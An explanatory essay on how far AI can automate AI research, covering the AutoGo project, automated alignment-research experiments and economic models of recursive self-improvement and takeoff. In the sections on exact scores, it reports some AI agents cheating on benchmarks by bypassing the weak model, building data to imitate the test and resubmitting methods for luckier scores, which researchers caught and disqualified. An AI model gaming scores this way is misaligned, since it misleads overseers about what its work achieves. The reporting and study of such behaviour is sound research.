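A takeoff could begin without AI having to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover, because the work that matters most for it is improving AI. Yudkowsky had this work in mind in 2008, and Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to begin with it, inside a data centre. If an AI can test research ideas quickly and identify the good ones with few resources, then AI research is close to a closed domain, and AlphaGo Zero is a useful guide to how fast that research could go. Otherwise, AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are weak evidence about takeoff, even if AI helps researchers a lot.

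### Research that happens on a computer

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. They write programs, train networks and measure the results, and many of these measurements are automatic. A computer can time a program, the loss measures how well a network fits its training data, and a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) gives a score within minutes or hours.

Jang built AutoGo to study how much of this work an AI could do by itself, and chose Go because its "data is cheap and signal is fast". He describes an experiment in ordinary language, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes the code, runs it on a small group of GPUs and reports the result. For some jobs, he gives Claude one number to improve, such as how many moves the program plays per second, and lets it work on its own.

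Jang hopes that an AI that learns to do research in Go could then do research in other fields. Losing games would quickly show that an idea was bad, and the engineering is much like that of training a language model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave the example of DeepMind, whose researchers started with games and now build language models. Patel replied that people used to blame Google's slow start with language models on its attachment to older methods. Jang agreed that it was too early to say.

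Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that new ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude already does that kind of work well. The essay supposes that people keep only the choice of direction, which it puts at less than a tenth of the work. If that share is 5 percent and AI does the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast.

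Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that AI may not need much "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, because running a very large number of cheap experiments might lead to the same discoveries.

### What a computer can't check quickly

Some of the most important judgements in research have no automatic score. Patel's example was scaling laws, which describe how a network improves as it gets bigger and trains on more data. They turned out to be very important, but he could not imagine an automatic test in 2015 that would have told the scaling-laws paper apart from any other paper with a graph in it. Deep learning took decades to succeed, and Jang said that for much of that time a researcher would have heard at every step that it was a bad idea. An AI that learned only from quick results would probably have dropped it.

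Failed experiments are also hard to interpret, whereas the final position in a game of Go determines who won. A new training method may do badly because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug. Patel recalled Sutskever saying that a strong belief in the right idea helps a researcher tell the difference and keep going.

Small experiments can also give misleading results. Jang said that improvements which work separately often don't add up, because they partly do the same job, and Patel had heard rumours of large training runs failing because two good ideas interacted badly. Jang suspects that some of the tricks that made KataGo efficient help much less on newer chips. So a laboratory may have to train a model at full size to be sure of an improvement. If each run takes three months and the laboratory does them one at a time, it gets four results a year, whereas AlphaGo Zero went through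 about 196 batches of games in three days.

AI research also needs chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, and another that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If companies divide their spending sensibly, the share that goes to pay is a rough measure of how much research responds to extra labour. Ten times as much labour, with the same number of chips, would then multiply research effort by only $10^{1/3}$, or about 2.2.

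That figure could be too high, since a researcher whose experiments are all waiting for chips may gain little from extra help, or too low, since good researchers get more out of the same chips, as Wu did with KataGo. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing was inconclusive.

Chips may also limit how much better algorithms are worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that progress in algorithms has mostly helped large training runs, and they illustrate this with an extreme case:

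$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is the AI's capability, $A$ is the quality of its algorithms and $T$ is the computing used to train it. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips raise $T$. If real AI is even partly like this, an AI that invented much better algorithms overnight would still have to wait for new data centres to benefit fully from them.

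### When the score is exact

AI has improved fastest at research tasks with a single measurable goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small network. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

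Anthropic ran the test and reported the result itself. It warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it should not be read as a speed-up in real training. Comparing models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative.

Even a real 52-fold gain in one part of the work can have a small effect on the whole. If that part accounts for half the cost of training, speeding it up 52 times cuts the total cost by 49 percent, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains like this to cause "growth spurts", which stop once the parts that AI cannot improve make up most of the cost. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

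Anthropic has also tested AI on research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels training data, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as if all the labels had been right.

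Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and scored 0.23. The AI agents scored 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found on a forum.

On data not used in its development, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for programming. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't apply it well, and they tried only one method. Still, this is the difficulty Jang and Patel described, in which a gain at small scale disappears at full scale.

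Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the larger model to choose it without using the smaller one. Wen and colleagues found and disqualified these cases.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, such as flattering users or stating falsehoods despite having the correct information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and then an automatic score.

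The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them shows no improvement, so a method could not succeed by doing very well on one and ignoring the others. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven behaviours that the human ideas covered, the best AI method beat the best human one, and the agents took about six hours on average to reach that point. However, the people had only one attempt, and the agents' winner was the best of about 150 methods, so it benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve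 their results, although in the earlier experiment agents had done much better when people gave each of them a different starting point.

These experiments come close to the conditions of Go, with many short attempts and an immediate score for each. But winning is the whole goal in Go, while a benchmark only approximates the behaviour people want. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve performance on a single benchmark, the results did not carry over to others. They also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate the test and resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. So people still have to design the score, and Wen and colleagues expect designing it to become the main bottleneck.

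### When somebody has to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI on research that has no fixed score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of computing to run the model, and additional GPU time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would for the conference.

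The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and run hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents struggled after their first setbacks. They tested their ideas on small or hand-picked data, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started again with a new approach. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

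The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If an AI could judge research reliably, its judgements could serve as a training signal, and even open-ended research would become more like Go. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one. The AI reviewers also mixed their serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight.

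Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it did find real data to work with. The repeated mistakes make it less likely that the failures came from one model or one set of tools.

The evidence is still thin. There were only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several leaders of the project, including Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge this could have affected the design. They surveyed 12 of their co-authors before the experiment, and nearly all the respondents incorrectly expected the engineering to defeat the agents. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits its abilities in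 advanced AI research.

Jang had a similar experience with AutoGo. He found Claude excellent at adjusting settings and running almost any experiment he described, but poor at choosing the next one. It did not check whether a line of work made sense, and he often found faults in the system himself by asking Claude the right question. He used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and thought stronger models might "completely" change this.

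Anthropic has some evidence that AI is getting better at such choices. Its researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person's choice or the model's was better. It preferred the model's choice 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

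This set of moments favours the models because it contains only cases where the person did badly. Anthropic also tried 127 moments where the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 percent of those. On an equal mixture of the two sets, Mythos Preview would win about 42 percent of the time, though nobody knows what mixture is typical of real work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on vague, hard-to-check questions could look convincing but contain mistakes that both people and AI miss. Anthropic thinks alignment research involves more of these questions than capabilities research does. If so, automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

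Kirgis and colleagues disagree with Anthropic mainly about how much AI development needs this kind of judgement. Anthropic thinks most AI development is incremental. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended research, and that such research may not be necessary for AI progress to speed up.

### How much faster research is going

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research overall come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May. It admits that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic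 thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest went at the old speed, research would go only about a third faster.

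Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They think this suggests that AI has become far more valuable in research, although spending on it is probably still low compared with pay and experiments. The figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much AI has sped up its research.

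Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains are large enough to feed on themselves. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They calculate that progress will keep accelerating, even without more people or chips, if

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $c$ is how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, $u$ is how much each index point adds to research effort, and $r$ is how much extra research effort improves algorithmic efficiency. They put $c$ at 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. They put $r$ at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the process to keep going, with each 1 percent gain in efficiency leading to another, each index point would therefore have to add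 about 15 percent to research effort.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown clearly that AI sped up engineering. Four times the output over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. A 1 percent gain in efficiency would then lead to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on.

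This is the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's pile of uranium, with each neutron setting off 0.56 more. The reaction dies out, but the whole series adds up to about 2.3, so each improvement from outside the loop would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much progress as it would alone. A feedback loop can therefore make research much faster without causing foom.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms for large models improve, and each gives a different threshold if the other figures stay the same.

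| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort each index point must add |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18 percent |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind that 9 percent is very likely too high. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many AI agents, which would raise the thresholds.

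An average can also hide a recent change. If the first doubling of output took 12 of the 16 points and the second took only four, the latest gains would be about 17 percent per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising, and they ask companies to publish the data needed to track it. A faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has climbed at a fairly steady rate since 2024, would be an independent sign that they are right.

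Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In a 2025 METR study, the median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that growth in effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

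Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and more slowly at messier jobs. They warn that companies with only slightly different technical skill could still end up with very unequal power. A narrow system could also broaden its own progress if, while trying to improve a benchmark, it discovered a way to learn new tasks from very little data.
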